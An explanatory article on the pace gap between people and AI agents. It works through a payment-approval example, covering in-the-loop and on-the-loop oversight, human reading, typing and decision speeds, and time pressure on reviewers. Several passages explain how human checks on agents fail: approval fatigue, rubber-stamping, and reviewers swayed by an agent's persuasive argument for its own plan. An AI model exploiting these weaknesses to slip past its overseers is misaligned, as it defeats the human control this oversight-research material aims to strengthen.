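# The bandwidth and latency gap between human operators and AI systems

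## What bandwidth and latency mean when a person works with an AI system

The bandwidth and latency gap is the difference in pace between people and the AI systems they use. People read, type, speak and decide at rates that have barely changed, while AI systems produce text and take actions many times faster, and one person can start several at once. The gap hardly matters when someone asks a chatbot a question and reads the answer in their own time. It matters more with an agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, sending messages or calling other software. An agent can delete a folder or send money while the person responsible for it is still reading about the previous step.

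Lawmakers and companies rely on the person working with an AI system as a safeguard. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and many agents stop to ask their users for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that users now have to both get work done through an agent and police it, and that the agent's intermediate steps pile up faster than anyone can properly review them. It is a position paper that draws on other people's research and includes no speed measurements of its own. Whether its claim holds for a given task depends on bandwidth and latency, both of which people commonly call "speed".

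### One round of the loop

An interaction loop is one full round of machine action and human response. Suppose an office manager types an instruction for an agent to pay the month's supplier invoices. The agent opens the invoices, matches each one to an order and prepares a payment. A notice appears on her screen, and she eventually sees it. She then has to understand who the payee is, what the money is for and whether the amount agrees with the order. She decides whether the payment should go ahead and responds with a click or a typed correction, and the agent continues.

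The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides the human share of such a loop in much the same way. Its method for analysing reactor operators' errors separates detection, understanding, decision-making and carrying out an action, and adds coordination between teams. The separation is useful because a remedy for one step often does nothing for the others. A louder alarm speeds up detection but not understanding. If the manager needs a total of 60 seconds and spends 50 of them understanding the payment, a perfect alarm and an instant button would together save her at most 10 seconds.

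She also limits the loop in two directions. She can tell the agent what she wants only by typing or speaking, and people put far less into words than they mean. "Pay this month's invoices" leaves out what to do about a duplicate, a disputed bill or a supplier whose bank details changed last week. The agent has to infer the rest or stop and ask. In the other direction, she has to take in what the agent did. To follow an agent closely, as Mitchell and colleagues describe the job, a supervisor would have to read its written reasoning, its choice of tools and the inputs it gives them, its changing plans, its exchanges with other software components and its final output. A four-word instruction can set off hours of this activity. Speeding up one direction does not speed up the other, so dictating instructions faster will not help her read the log.

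### Bits and tokens

Measurements of these flows often use the bit, which is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit if both answers were equally likely, and a choice among eight equally likely options carries three. Predictable answers carry less. If the manager approves 99 payments in 100, and nobody can tell in advance which one she will refuse, her answers carry about 0.08 bits each on average. If she approves everything, they carry none. Bits don't measure importance, so refusing a fraudulent transfer and choosing between two fonts can both amount to one bit.

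A token is the unit of text that a language model produces. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, though the ratio varies with the text and the language. Some models also generate reasoning tokens that never appear in the answer, so a model can produce many more tokens than the reader sees.

### Why more checkers cure one problem and not the other

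Bandwidth, or throughput, is how much information or how many decisions a person or machine can handle per unit of time. Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it. TidBITS's *Bandwidth and Latency*, an old explainer for home modem owners, illustrates the difference with aircraft. A Boeing 747 carried 500 passengers at about 500 miles per hour, and Concorde carried 100 at about 1,350. Concorde got a single traveller there sooner, but an airline moving 1,500 people with one plane would have done better with the 747, which needed three trips to Concorde's fifteen.

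A modem running at 33,000 bits per second could send ten characters of text in 2.4 milliseconds, but the modem link added a fixed delay of about 100 milliseconds, so the text took about 102 milliseconds to arrive. Splitting the text across 80 phone lines, with one bit on each, would not have removed the fixed delay.

If an agent proposes a payment every 10 seconds, a person who needs 60 seconds to check each one can check only one in six. Unless she objects, the payments go out, so five in six go out unchecked. This is a bandwidth failure, and hiring can fix it. With five more checkers and the payments dealt out in turn, every payment gets its full minute. A real office would need a few more than six people, because payments come in bursts and checkers take breaks. Without hiring, she can choose which payments to check. If most of the money is in one payment in six and she can tell which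 one, she may lose rather little.

In another version of the example, the agent sends a single payment, which becomes final 2 seconds later. The checker has no other work, but her check still takes 60 seconds, so she finishes 58 seconds too late. This is a latency failure, and adding people does not help. A hundred colleagues doing the same check would each finish just as late. If they split the check, with one looking at the payee and another at the amount, each would still have to notice the payment and read something, and then they would have to pool their answers.

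The outcome in the second case depends on the time to harm, which is the time between a machine's action and the point after which nobody can prevent or undo its effect. Here it is 2 seconds. If a bank held every payment for ten minutes, the time to harm would increase to ten minutes and the same checker would be fast enough, but honest payments would also arrive ten minutes later.

A shortage of bandwidth can also cause delay. Suppose the agent proposes a payment every 10 seconds, and the person takes 60 seconds to check each one before it can be sent. After an hour, the agent has proposed 360 payments and the person has checked 60, so 300 are waiting. The newest will wait five hours. Extra checkers would shorten the time payments spend in the queue, but each check would still take 60 seconds.

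Reactor engineers routinely compare the time operators have with the time they need. In one analysis published by the NRC, analysts used a computer model of a two-loop pressurized water reactor to simulate accidents in which operators must act by hand, for instance to start the backup feedwater supply. They calculated the latest an operator could act and still keep the plant within its safety criteria, then compared that with the time the action takes. Operators had more time than they needed, and the analysts counted the difference as a margin.

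NRC's *Item B-17*, which dates from 1978, concerned a time criterion for deciding whether a nuclear plant must automate an action that operators would have only a short time to take. To estimate the benefit of automation, the staff assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early phase of an accident and once in 1,000 later on, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. The staff described the uncertainties as very large. The agency closed the item in 2000 without new requirements, reasoning that better training, plant-specific simulators and improved emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. Physics fixes a reactor's time windows, so engineers can calculate them beforehand. But when an AI agent has access to someone's files, email and bank account, the time before harm occurs changes from one action to the next, and in many cases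 probably nobody has worked it out.

### In the loop and on the loop

The payment example switched halfway through from payments that go out unless someone objects to payments that wait for approval. The first arrangement is usually called "human on the loop", where the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The second is called "human in the loop", where the machine waits for a person's decision before it acts.

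Much of this vocabulary comes from the debate about weapons, where speed was the reason for moving people from in the loop to on the loop. The US Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of 2009, a long-range plan for drones, forecast that by 2047 technology would cut the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to micro- or nanoseconds. Its planners concluded that people would increasingly monitor "the execution of certain decisions" rather than make each one. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, has a third category, out of the loop, for weapons that select targets and fire with no human input, or with a human supervisor whose role is so limited that the supervision is nominal. By that reasoning, a checker who has 2 seconds to do a 60-second check is out of the loop.

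Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if there is no output without her contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default and she can divert it. Baum and Laux point to a well-known scale of automation on which the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Doing nothing therefore blocks the suggestion at level 5 and allows it at level 6.

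This is why neither failure in the payment example can happen behind a real gate. The agent that proposes six payments a minute runs at a sixth of its pace, and the single urgent payment leaves a minute late. The gap remains as waiting, which people dislike. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest kind and the slowest, and says it decays into rubber-stamping when volume rises. Mitchell and colleagues call this decay "approval fatigue". A mandatory sign-off remains a gate in Baum and Laux's sense however routine it becomes, so a company can truthfully report a human in the loop long after reviewers have stopped reading what they approve. Baum and Laux state that the right causal position is usually necessary for effective oversight but never enough. The person also needs the information, and the ability and authority to use it.

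People on the loop can prevent different things depending on when they act. Someone watching live may be able to stop a payment, while someone reviewing records afterwards can only improve later ones. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) review afterwards. They read transcripts of students' conversations with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers, which comes too late for a student who has already read a wrong one. Baum and Laux add a third possibility, where a person sets limits before the system runs. Their example is a car's emergency brake, which fires too fast for any driver to intervene, though a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity in advance. For the payment that clears in 2 seconds, the equivalent would be a cap on the amount or a list of permitted payees. Advance limits only work if someone foresees the bad case, but Baum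 and Laux suggest they may remain workable for agents too fast to supervise live, and leave the fuller argument to later work.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls human approval of each action by a long-running agent "impossible by construction". That seems too strong, since agents already stop and ask. But it looks hard to keep the approvals meaningful and the agent fast at the same time. The paper proposes matching the type of oversight to the stakes, so that a person monitors ordinary cases and the agent waits for approval only above a certain value.

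### What would rule a loop out, and what kind of evidence could show it

Under the definitions above, live human control fails when the human steps take longer than the time to harm, or when work arrives faster than the available people can check it and nobody is willing to slow the machine down. Formal models of one person supervising many machines quantify the second condition.

Whether better interfaces would change the answer depends on how the checker spends the 60 seconds. Suppose she spends 45 of them looking for the matching invoice. A display that puts the invoice next to the payment cuts the check to 15 seconds, and she now covers four payments in six. The old display imposed a channel limit, set by how fast information can get to or from a person. If she instead spends the 45 seconds wondering whether the supplier is genuine, the new display does little for her, because she faces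 a comprehension limit, set by what she can understand or judge however much time she has. Even a real gain may be temporary, since a fourfold improvement in checking speed is cancelled out once the agent's pace has doubled twice. A 15-second check is also still too slow for the payment that clears in 2 seconds.

Different kinds of evidence on these questions support different conclusions. Laboratory measurements give fairly firm figures for how fast people read, type and react, and for how fast models generate text, but mostly on tasks much simpler than judging an agent's work. Calculations and models show what must follow if their assumptions hold. The payment example is a calculation of this kind, and its result depends on the fixed 60 seconds. An incident report can establish that a certain kind of loop has failed at least once, and sometimes how many seconds people had. It is little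 help in estimating how often such loops fail, since people rarely write reports when nothing goes wrong. Field studies record what people do with real agents at work, but causes are hard to identify because people who choose to run many agents at once may differ in skill or temperament from those who run one. An experiment that randomly assigns people to different displays can isolate a cause, but usually with short tasks and low stakes. Trials of brain implants tend to have a handful of participants, which is enough to show that a faster channel can work for someone but too few to predict what it would do for an office manager with 300 payments waiting.

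## How fast people read, type and speak

The manager in the payment example spends some of the 60 seconds reading, and some typing or speaking if the answer takes more than a click. Researchers have measured how fast people do all three, mostly with easy material, so the rates below give close to the minimum time a check could take.

### Reading and listening

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies of silent reading with 18,573 participants and estimated an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. At that rate the checker could read about a page in her 60 seconds if she did nothing else. The studies' averages varied widely, with a standard deviation of 51 words a minute, and Brysbaert puts most adults between 175 and 300. The participants were healthy adults aged 17 to 60, mostly university students, reading ordinary prose in their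 first language. One team found that people from outside the university read at 218 words a minute, compared with 248 for students.

Many textbooks and software designers use a higher reading speed of 300 words a minute. Brysbaert traces one influential version of this figure to a table of data from ten readers, who were apparently undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Eye movements largely determine how fast people read. A reader's gaze stops about four times a second and takes in seven or eight letters at each stop. At seven letters a stop and 240 stops a minute, a person reads 1,680 letters a minute, or about 280 words if each word is counted as five letters and a space. People who seem to read much faster are mostly skipping. Someone who gets through a 40,000-word newspaper in an hour covers 667 words a minute but reads only a fraction of them. Software that flashes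 words one at a time in a fixed spot removes the eye movements, but readers understand somewhat less.

Harder text takes longer to read. Brysbaert's rule of thumb for English is to multiply 238 words a minute by 4.6 and divide by the text's average word length in letters. His own article averages 5.1 letters a word, which gives 215 words a minute. For fiction, which uses shorter words, the rule gives 261, and 48 keen readers who timed themselves reading their next book averaged 260. Word length doesn't capture all of the difficulty. For one set of hard passages, the rule predicts 203 words a minute, but people read at 182. People also read more slowly in a second language. Dutch speakers with reasonably good English read half a novel in each language and were 17 percent slower in English.

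Reading aloud averages 183 words a minute across 77 studies with 5,965 participants, and audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180. Listeners can follow faster speech. An older review that Brysbaert cites found that comprehension declines slowly as recordings speed up to about 275 words a minute, then more quickly. Other researchers disagree about how much recordings can be sped up before comprehension suffers, and one pair found losses with any compression of a formal lecture. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, an experiment that followed Brysbaert's review, reports that people's reading rate and their most efficient listening rate are highly similar. So if an agent read its log aloud to the office manager, she would probably not take in more words a minute than she does from the screen. Listening would leave her eyes free, but she could not easily glance back at a missed line.

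### Typing

*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of an online test that 168,960 volunteers completed. Each volunteer read, memorised and typed 15 sentences, one at a time, typing as quickly and accurately as possible. They averaged 52 words a minute, with a standard deviation of about 20. The fastest tenth typed above about 78 words a minute and the slowest tenth below about 26. Aalto University's press release about the study, *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes*, reports that most people typed 30 to 60 words a minute and some exceeded 120, so speeds extend further above the average than below it.

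The volunteers came from a commercial website that offers typing courses and tests. Their average age was 24.5, and 72 percent had taken a typing course. About 406,000 people started the test, and fewer than half finished it. These volunteers may well type faster than the average office worker.

A "word" in typing research is any five characters, including spaces, so the average volunteer typed about 258 characters a minute, or roughly 46 non-fiction words of ordinary length. Timing ran from the first keypress to the last, so the rate includes backspacing over mistakes but not reading the sentence. Dhakal and colleagues chose copying because it separates hand movement from composing, editing and proofreading, which someone writing an instruction to an agent must also do.

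People type more slowly on phones. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, Palin, Feit and colleagues ran a similar copying test with 37,370 volunteers, who averaged 36 words a minute with an uncorrected error rate of 2.3 percent.

### Speaking and dictating

Brysbaert reports that other estimates of speech rate are close to the audiobook range of 140 to 180 words a minute. Few people could keep up that pace all day. A study of ten men concluded that 120 words a minute was acceptable for eight hours of speaking against background noise.

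At 150 words a minute, speech is nearly three times as fast as typing at 52, but the speaker has to find and fix the mistakes that speech recognition makes. Suppose the office manager wants to give her agent a 100-word instruction covering duplicates, disputed bills and changed bank details. Typing it takes 116 seconds and saying it takes 40, which leaves 76 seconds for corrections. If each correction takes 10 seconds, dictation is faster as long as the software makes no more than seven mistakes. On a phone, where typing takes 166 seconds, dictation is faster with up to twelve mistakes.

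The 10 seconds is a guess, and a trial that timed the same people typing and dictating would be better evidence. The calculation also assumes that she already knows what she wants to say. If she has to work out what should happen to a disputed bill, she will pause for as long with a microphone as with a keyboard, and dictation will save a smaller share of her time.

### Reading computer code

Programmers who supervise coding agents read code as well as prose. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of a tool for supervising several coding agents at once, states that focused humans read 20 to 40 lines a minute. It cites a blog post by a software developer, *Your Agent Writes Faster Than You Can Read* (Crosley, 2026), but the post gives 20 to 40 lines a minute as the rate at which a focused developer produces code. Crosley says in a footnote that he estimated this rate from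 the code changes he committed before he began using agents, and he calls his numbers illustrative.

The reading rate is one person's estimate of his writing rate, and it looks high even for writing. At 258 characters a minute, writing 20 lines a minute would allow 13 characters per line, and 40 lines would allow six. Autocompletion and pasting could explain some of the difference. A commit history also doesn't record how long the programmer spent at the keyboard.

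Crosley also suggests in the post that anyone who reviews 100 changed lines in under a minute is scrolling rather than reading. That would put the upper limit for reading at 100 lines a minute, but it is another rule of thumb. Long and colleagues cite the same post for their claim that AI systems generate output five to seven times faster than people can read or comprehend it. That ratio matches Crosley's rate for his agent divided by his rate for human writing, so it doesn't measure reading either.

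Lines a minute may be a poor measure of how fast people read code. Shamy and Feitelson note in *Identifying Lines and Interpreting Vertical Jumps in Eye Tracking Studies* that people reading code make many vertical jumps, unlike people reading text. A line that calls a function might take a second to read but several minutes to check if the reader has to find out what the function does.

### The rates side by side

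At three quarters of a word per token, one token a second is 45 words a minute. A reading speed of 238 words a minute is therefore about 5.3 tokens a second, the figure Long and colleagues use. The conversion is rough for typing, because typing speed is measured in five-character words, but both this conversion and a count of four characters per token give about 1.1 tokens a second.

| Activity | Words a minute | Tokens a second | Source |
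|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 (most adults 175–300) | 5.3 (3.9–6.7) | Brysbaert, 190 studies |
| Silent reading, fiction | 260 | 5.8 | Brysbaert, 48 readers |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 4.1 | Brysbaert, 77 studies |
| Speaking, or listening at normal speed | 140–180 | 3.1–4.0 | Brysbaert, audiobooks |
| Listening to speeded speech, before comprehension declines faster | about 275 | 6.1 | Older review in Brysbaert |
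| Marking a wrong word in college-level text | 130–212 | 2.9–4.7 | Older tests in Brysbaert |
| Reading in order to recall | about 100 | 2.2 | Brysbaert |
| Typing on a computer, copying | 52 (slowest tenth below 26, fastest above 78) | 1.1 (0.6, 1.7) | Dhakal and colleagues |
| Typing on a phone, copying | 36 | 0.8 | Palin and colleagues |
| Dictating, with three 10-second corrections per 100 words | 86 | 1.9 | Calculated from 150 words a minute |
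| Code | 20–40 lines, for writing | Lines vary too much to convert | Crosley, own estimate |

### Why reviewing is slower than reading

Brysbaert left out studies of proofreading and of studying to learn facts, and in nearly all the studies he kept, readers were asked only easy questions afterwards. His figure of 238 words a minute therefore applies to people following a text they have no reason to doubt, whereas a reviewer has to ask whether the text is true.

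Some older reading tests come closer to review. They asked people to mark the one word in each short paragraph that spoiled its sense. With paragraphs at primary-school level, undergraduates covered about 309 words a minute. With college-level paragraphs, first-year students covered 212 on one test, and students on another averaged 154 in 1928 and 130 in 1978. Harder vocabulary probably explains part of the slower speeds on these tests. But Tinker, a leading reading researcher of the time, objected that the harder tests forced people to trade speed against accuracy, which suggests to Brysbaert that the wrong words were hard to notice in normal reading. That made the tests poor measures of reading speed but more relevant to review, since an agent's mistakes may also be hard to notice. The students had an advantage over a reviewer, because they knew that every paragraph contained a mistake.

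People who expect to recall a text afterwards read at about 100 words a minute, and sometimes much more slowly. In an experiment by Dirix and colleagues that Brysbaert cites, participants read texts at 189 words a minute and studied matched texts at 54. Much of the extra time goes on returning to earlier passages and working out how the parts fit together, and not necessarily on looking longer at each word. A reviewer has to do something similar when comparing an agent's final summary with what it did earlier.

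Laboratory readers also know that someone is watching. Brysbaert describes a study by Daniel and Woody in which undergraduates read the same textbook chapter either under observation or at home. The observed group took 34 minutes, and the home group reported taking 69. Both did equally well on a quiz, although the home group took it later. In another study, readers said that their thoughts had wandered during 36 percent of the sentences sampled from easy texts and 42 percent of those from difficult ones.

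If the agent's log of the month's payments is 1,000 words long, the manager needs a little over four minutes to read it at 238 words a minute, ten minutes at 100, and more than 18 at 54. These times don't include opening an order or phoning a supplier about new bank details.

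## How long people take to decide, with more options and less time

After the office manager reads the agent's log, she still has to choose a response. Psychologists have timed choices since the nineteenth century, mostly with lamps, keys and simple shapes that people understand almost instantly, so the times they report are usually under a second. Some recent experiments are closer to her job because they give people an AI system's advice, sometimes under a time limit.

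### Hick's law

In 1952 the psychologist William Hick published experiments with ten lamps in an irregular circle. A device lit one lamp at random every five seconds, and the participant, who had a finger on each of ten telegraph keys, pressed the key that belonged to it. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *How Relevant is Hick’s Law for HCI?*, a review for researchers who study computer interfaces, describe what he did. Hick was the only participant in his first experiment. He practised for more than 8,000 trials, varied the number of lamps from two to ten and discarded his wrong presses. His reaction time rose with the number of lamps, but each added lamp cost less than the one before. The equation for this pattern became known as Hick's law:

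RT = a + b log₂(n + 1)

RT is the reaction time and n is the number of equally likely options. The constant a is the time that doesn't depend on the number of options, such as the time to move the finger, and b is the extra time for each bit of uncertainty. Researchers have to estimate both from data (Vertegaal, Tarun and colleagues, 2025, *Interactive Inference*). Hick added 1 to n because the participant is also unsure whether any lamp is about to light.

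Liu and colleagues put b at about 200 milliseconds per bit in the lamp experiment. Hick concluded that time was proportional to the information a person extracts, which implies that a is near zero. With those values, choosing among 2 options takes 0.32 seconds, 8 options take 0.63 and 32 take 1.01, so going from 8 options to 32 adds less than 0.4 seconds. If a is 0.2 seconds instead, each time rises by 0.2 seconds and the differences stay the same. The 32-option figure is an extrapolation, since Hick stopped at ten lamps and Liu and colleagues trust the law only between 1 and 4 bits, or up to about 16 options. Above that range, it tends to overestimate the time.

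Hick borrowed his explanation from information theory, then a new field, and treated a person as a communication channel that takes in a fixed number of bits per second. If that is right, the number of lamps matters only because it changes how uncertain the participant is. Ray Hyman tested this in 1953 with participants who answered each light by calling out a word. He raised uncertainty by adding lights, by making them equally likely, and by making each light harder to predict from the ones before it. With all three methods, reaction time rose in a straight line with the average information, up to about 3 bits.

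Other researchers accept the pattern more readily than the explanation. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes the psychologist Donald Laming's objection that the theorem behind channel capacity depends on elaborate coding of messages, which is impossible for someone who sees one lamp at a time. Memory may explain much of the effect. With fewer options, each one comes up more often and more recently, so its response is fresher in memory. *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* (van 't Wout, 2017) held frequency and recency constant for some of the signals, and the slowdown from having more options shrank by about two-thirds for those signals.

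### When the number of options stops mattering, and when it matters more

Practice reduces the extra time people need to decide when they have more options. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which two months of practice cut this extra time from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit, and another in which a participant who had practised for six months chose among ten options as fast as between two. Natural pairings of signal and response have a similar effect. Extra options add almost no time when people rest their fingers on vibrating keys and press whichever one vibrates, or when they read digits aloud. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005) report in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection* that eye movements take no longer to start when there are more possible targets.

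Liu and colleagues also reanalysed data from people moving a mouse pointer to a highlighted command, where the slope was 4 milliseconds per bit. The table applies Hick's equation to these slopes.

| Task | Milliseconds per bit | Extra time for 8 options over 2 | Extra time for 32 options over 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hick's lamps and keys | 200 | 0.32 seconds | 0.69 seconds |
| Choice task before two months of practice | 73 | 0.12 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
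| Same task after two months | 23 | 0.04 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Pointing at a highlighted command | 4 | 0.006 seconds | 0.014 seconds |

Clicking "approve" or "refuse" is a familiar action with two options, so Hick's law has almost nothing to add to the manager's 60 seconds.

When people have to read the options, the time they take grows in proportion to the number of options. Suppose an operator has to match an invoice to one of 32 open orders, each with a 20-word description. At 238 words a minute, reading one description takes about 5 seconds, so reading all 32 takes 161 seconds, compared with 40 for 8 and 10 for 2. If the operator has to compare every order with every other, perhaps to find duplicates, the time grows faster still, because 8 orders make 28 pairs and 32 make 496. Sorting the list by supplier reduces the time, because the operator can skip most of the orders. Liu and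 colleagues point out that search times in ordered lists also grow logarithmically, but for reasons unrelated to Hick's law.

Liu and colleagues find that the law supports showing people all their choices at once, though designers often cite it as a reason to show fewer. Their example is a website with 32 items, and they use the simpler form of the equation, log₂ n. Choosing from a single page takes a + 5b. If the designer scatters the items at random over four pages, a visitor opens 2.5 pages on average, at a + 3b each, for a total of 2.5a + 7.5b. Four labelled categories take 2a + 5b. With a and b both at 0.2 seconds, the totals are 1.2, 2.0 and 1.4 seconds. Grouping options helps because it leaves people less to read. At 5 seconds each, reading four labels and then eight orders takes about a minute, instead of 161 seconds for all 32.

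### Trading accuracy for speed

Hick discarded his mistakes, but in most work mistakes matter more than a few milliseconds. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews more than a century of research on how speed and accuracy relate. In 1911 Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and asked which was longer. When he sorted the answers by how long each had taken, he found that accuracy varied systematically with time.

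According to the dominant explanation, people collect noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then respond. A low threshold gives quick answers, but noise can carry the total past the wrong threshold before it has time to average out. A simple version of the model shows how much more evidence is needed for greater accuracy. Suppose the manager is deciding whether a payment is genuine, both answers are equally likely at the start, and each clue she finds points to the right answer 60 percent of the time. She decides when one side is ahead by a set number of clues. With a lead of three, she is right 77 percent of the time and needs about 8 clues on average. With a lead of five, she is right 88 percent of the time and needs 19. With a lead of ten, she is right 98 percent of the time and needs 48. Going from 88 to 98 percent therefore takes about 29 extra clues, roughly one and a half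 times the 19 needed to reach 88 percent.

Some researchers proposed a simpler account, that hurried people mix careful answers with pure guesses. This fits very easy tasks. But when Swensson asked people to judge the lengths of rectangles, a harder task, and removed the likely guesses, accuracy still varied with time. Reed then prevented quick guesses by letting people respond only on a signal, and accuracy still depended on how long they had looked.

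Instructions alone can change the threshold. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, the fitted threshold was 1.63 when the instructions stressed accuracy and 1.29 when they stressed speed, in the model's units. *A drift–diffusion decomposition of conditions that influence shallow (“good enough”) processing* reports a similar shift for people judging sentences they heard. It also found that evidence built up more slowly for implausible sentences than for plausible ones. If the same is true of payment requests, rushing would do the most harm on the odd requests, which are the ones most worth catching.

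Heitz describes an experiment in which he and Engle gave people with high and low working memory a letter-identification task with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On the hard trials, both groups were near chance at the fastest speeds and appeared equally accurate when they had enough time. Between those extremes, the group with high working memory gained accuracy faster as the time allowed increased. A company that tests prospective supervisors without a time limit could therefore miss a difference that appears under time pressure.

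A fast pace of requests can lower the threshold even without a deadline. If the next trial arrives soon after each response, a person who wants the most correct answers per minute should answer faster and accept more errors. Heitz cites experiments in which some people, though not all, adjust this way. An agent that sends a new approval request the moment the last one closes may have the same effect on the manager. This strategy suits a laboratory, where an error loses one point, but works poorly for payments, where one fraudulent transfer can cost more than hundreds of quick approvals save.

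### One decision at a time

People also slow down when they have to make two decisions close together. In the usual experiment, a participant responds as fast as possible to two signals, such as a tone and a picture, and the experimenter varies the time between them. *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* describes the typical result, in which the response to the second signal gets slower as the gap shrinks, while the response to the first hardly changes. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

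*Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* sets out the standard explanation, which divides each task into perceiving the signal, choosing a response and carrying it out. People can perceive one signal while responding to another, but they choose responses one at a time. Suppose perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 200 and moving 100, so that either task alone takes 400. The picture appears 50 milliseconds after the tone. Counting from the tone, the participant has perceived the picture by 150 milliseconds but is choosing a response to the tone until 300. The choice about the picture waits for 150 milliseconds, and the response comes 550 milliseconds after the picture appeared. If the picture appears 200 milliseconds or more after the tone, there is no wait.

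*Dual task interference on early perceptual processing* calls the effect highly robust and gives the example of a driver who must brake suddenly while busy with something else. People also make more mistakes about the later signal when something else quickly replaces it on screen, which is a reason not to let approval notices disappear by themselves.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* contrasts the view that the limit is built into the mind with the view that people choose to handle one task at a time. *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that hundreds of studies have confirmed that the bottleneck is in choosing a response, but that nobody has explained why. The answer matters for training, because people can in principle unlearn a strategy. The laboratory delays last a fraction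 of a second, but if two urgent payments arrived together and the manager could likewise judge only one at a time, the other would wait a full minute.

### Experts who do not compare options

Fire commanders decide in seconds even when there are far more than ten possible answers. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed commanders about fires they had fought, and the commanders reported that they rarely compared options. Klein called his account of this recognition-primed decision-making. An experienced commander recognises a fire as a familiar kind, and a course of action comes to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out and, if it wouldn't work, adjusts it or considers the next idea. The commander acts on the first workable option and doesn't look for the best one.

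On this account, the number of possible actions hardly affects the time, because the expert considers them one by one and usually stops early. Most of the effort goes into recognising the situation. The evidence is limited because people don't always know how they reached a decision, and a commander who put out a fire cannot say whether another plan would have done it sooner. Quick recognition can also go wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for emergency medicine, notes that clinicians there often lack time and information and so rely on rules of thumb, which can lead to errors when they don't fit the case.

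Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, later agreed on when to trust this kind of judgement. The situation must contain regular cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them from feedback. An accounts manager who has handled invoices for twenty years probably meets both conditions for ordinary payments. A fraudulent invoice is harder to judge because someone designed it to look normal. Her intuition about an agent's mistakes may also be weak, since she has worked with the agent for only a few months and may never hear about the errors she let through.

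### AI advice with a time limit

Swaroop and colleagues (2024) compared ways of giving people AI advice, with and without time pressure. According to *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, some participants saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision, some saw it afterwards, and some had a mix that included no advice. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first responded fastest, with accuracy similar to the others'. Similar average accuracy doesn't show how often people accepted wrong advice, because the benefit of accepting correct advice could have offset those errors. An agent's approval request always puts the recommendation first, which was the fastest arrangement under time pressure in this experiment.

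*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, measured reliance on AI directly, using the weight of advice. This is normally the share of the distance a person moves from their own estimate towards the AI's. If a pathologist first estimates 30 percent, the AI estimates 50 and the pathologist's final answer is 40, the weight is 0.5. The same 28 people averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. The increase is modest and the sample small, though the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017). A higher weight isn't an error in itself, because moving towards the AI's estimate helps whenever that estimate is closer to the truth.

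In the same experiment, people who were more confident in their own ability relied slightly less on the AI, while people who felt more confident during the AI-assisted part relied on it more. So a checker who feels sure of a decision may feel that way because of the AI's advice.

In another experiment that *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites, by contrast, people with more time to decide were more likely to give up their first answer and accept the AI's recommendation. People can use extra time to check advice, but they can also be persuaded by it, and two other experiments suggest that this is common. Neither appears to have imposed a time limit. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated longer but tended to defer to the AI more when it was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared an AI prediction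 alone with predictions accompanied by explanations from a language model. The explanations raised reliance, largely on trials where the prediction was wrong, and didn't improve accuracy. People took longest with the most persuasive explanations, though their times varied a great deal.

A company therefore could not confirm from a time log alone that its approvals were careful. An approval made in one second almost certainly involved no check, but a reviewer who took a minute may have spent it reading the agent's argument for its own plan instead of checking the plan.

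Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before a chatbot's answer began to appear. The length of the wait didn't change how often people sent prompts or copied text. But those who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful, and many participants took a delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating. The delay was artificial, so it had no bearing on the quality of the answer.

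### From lamps to an agent's plan

In nearly all the experiments with lamps and lines, participants know the possible answers in advance and the evidence is in front of them. The manager has to think of what could be wrong with a payment before she can look for it, and the evidence may be in another system or with the supplier. More time at the screen helps only as long as it brings new evidence. If nothing in the invoice or the log distinguishes a real supplier from a fake one, she will know little more after studying them for an hour than after a minute.

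Some of the laboratory findings probably apply to longer judgements too. People make more errors when they have less evidence, whatever the timescale, and they are likely to be less careful when requests come close together. The reaction times apply only to the final click. By Hick's equation, choosing between two buttons takes 0.32 seconds, about half a percent of a 60-second check.

She could therefore press "stop" within the 2 seconds before the payment becomes final if a red light came on whenever something was wrong. But software would have to decide when to turn on the light, and if it could do that reliably, it could also block the payment without her.

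## Estimates of total human information throughput

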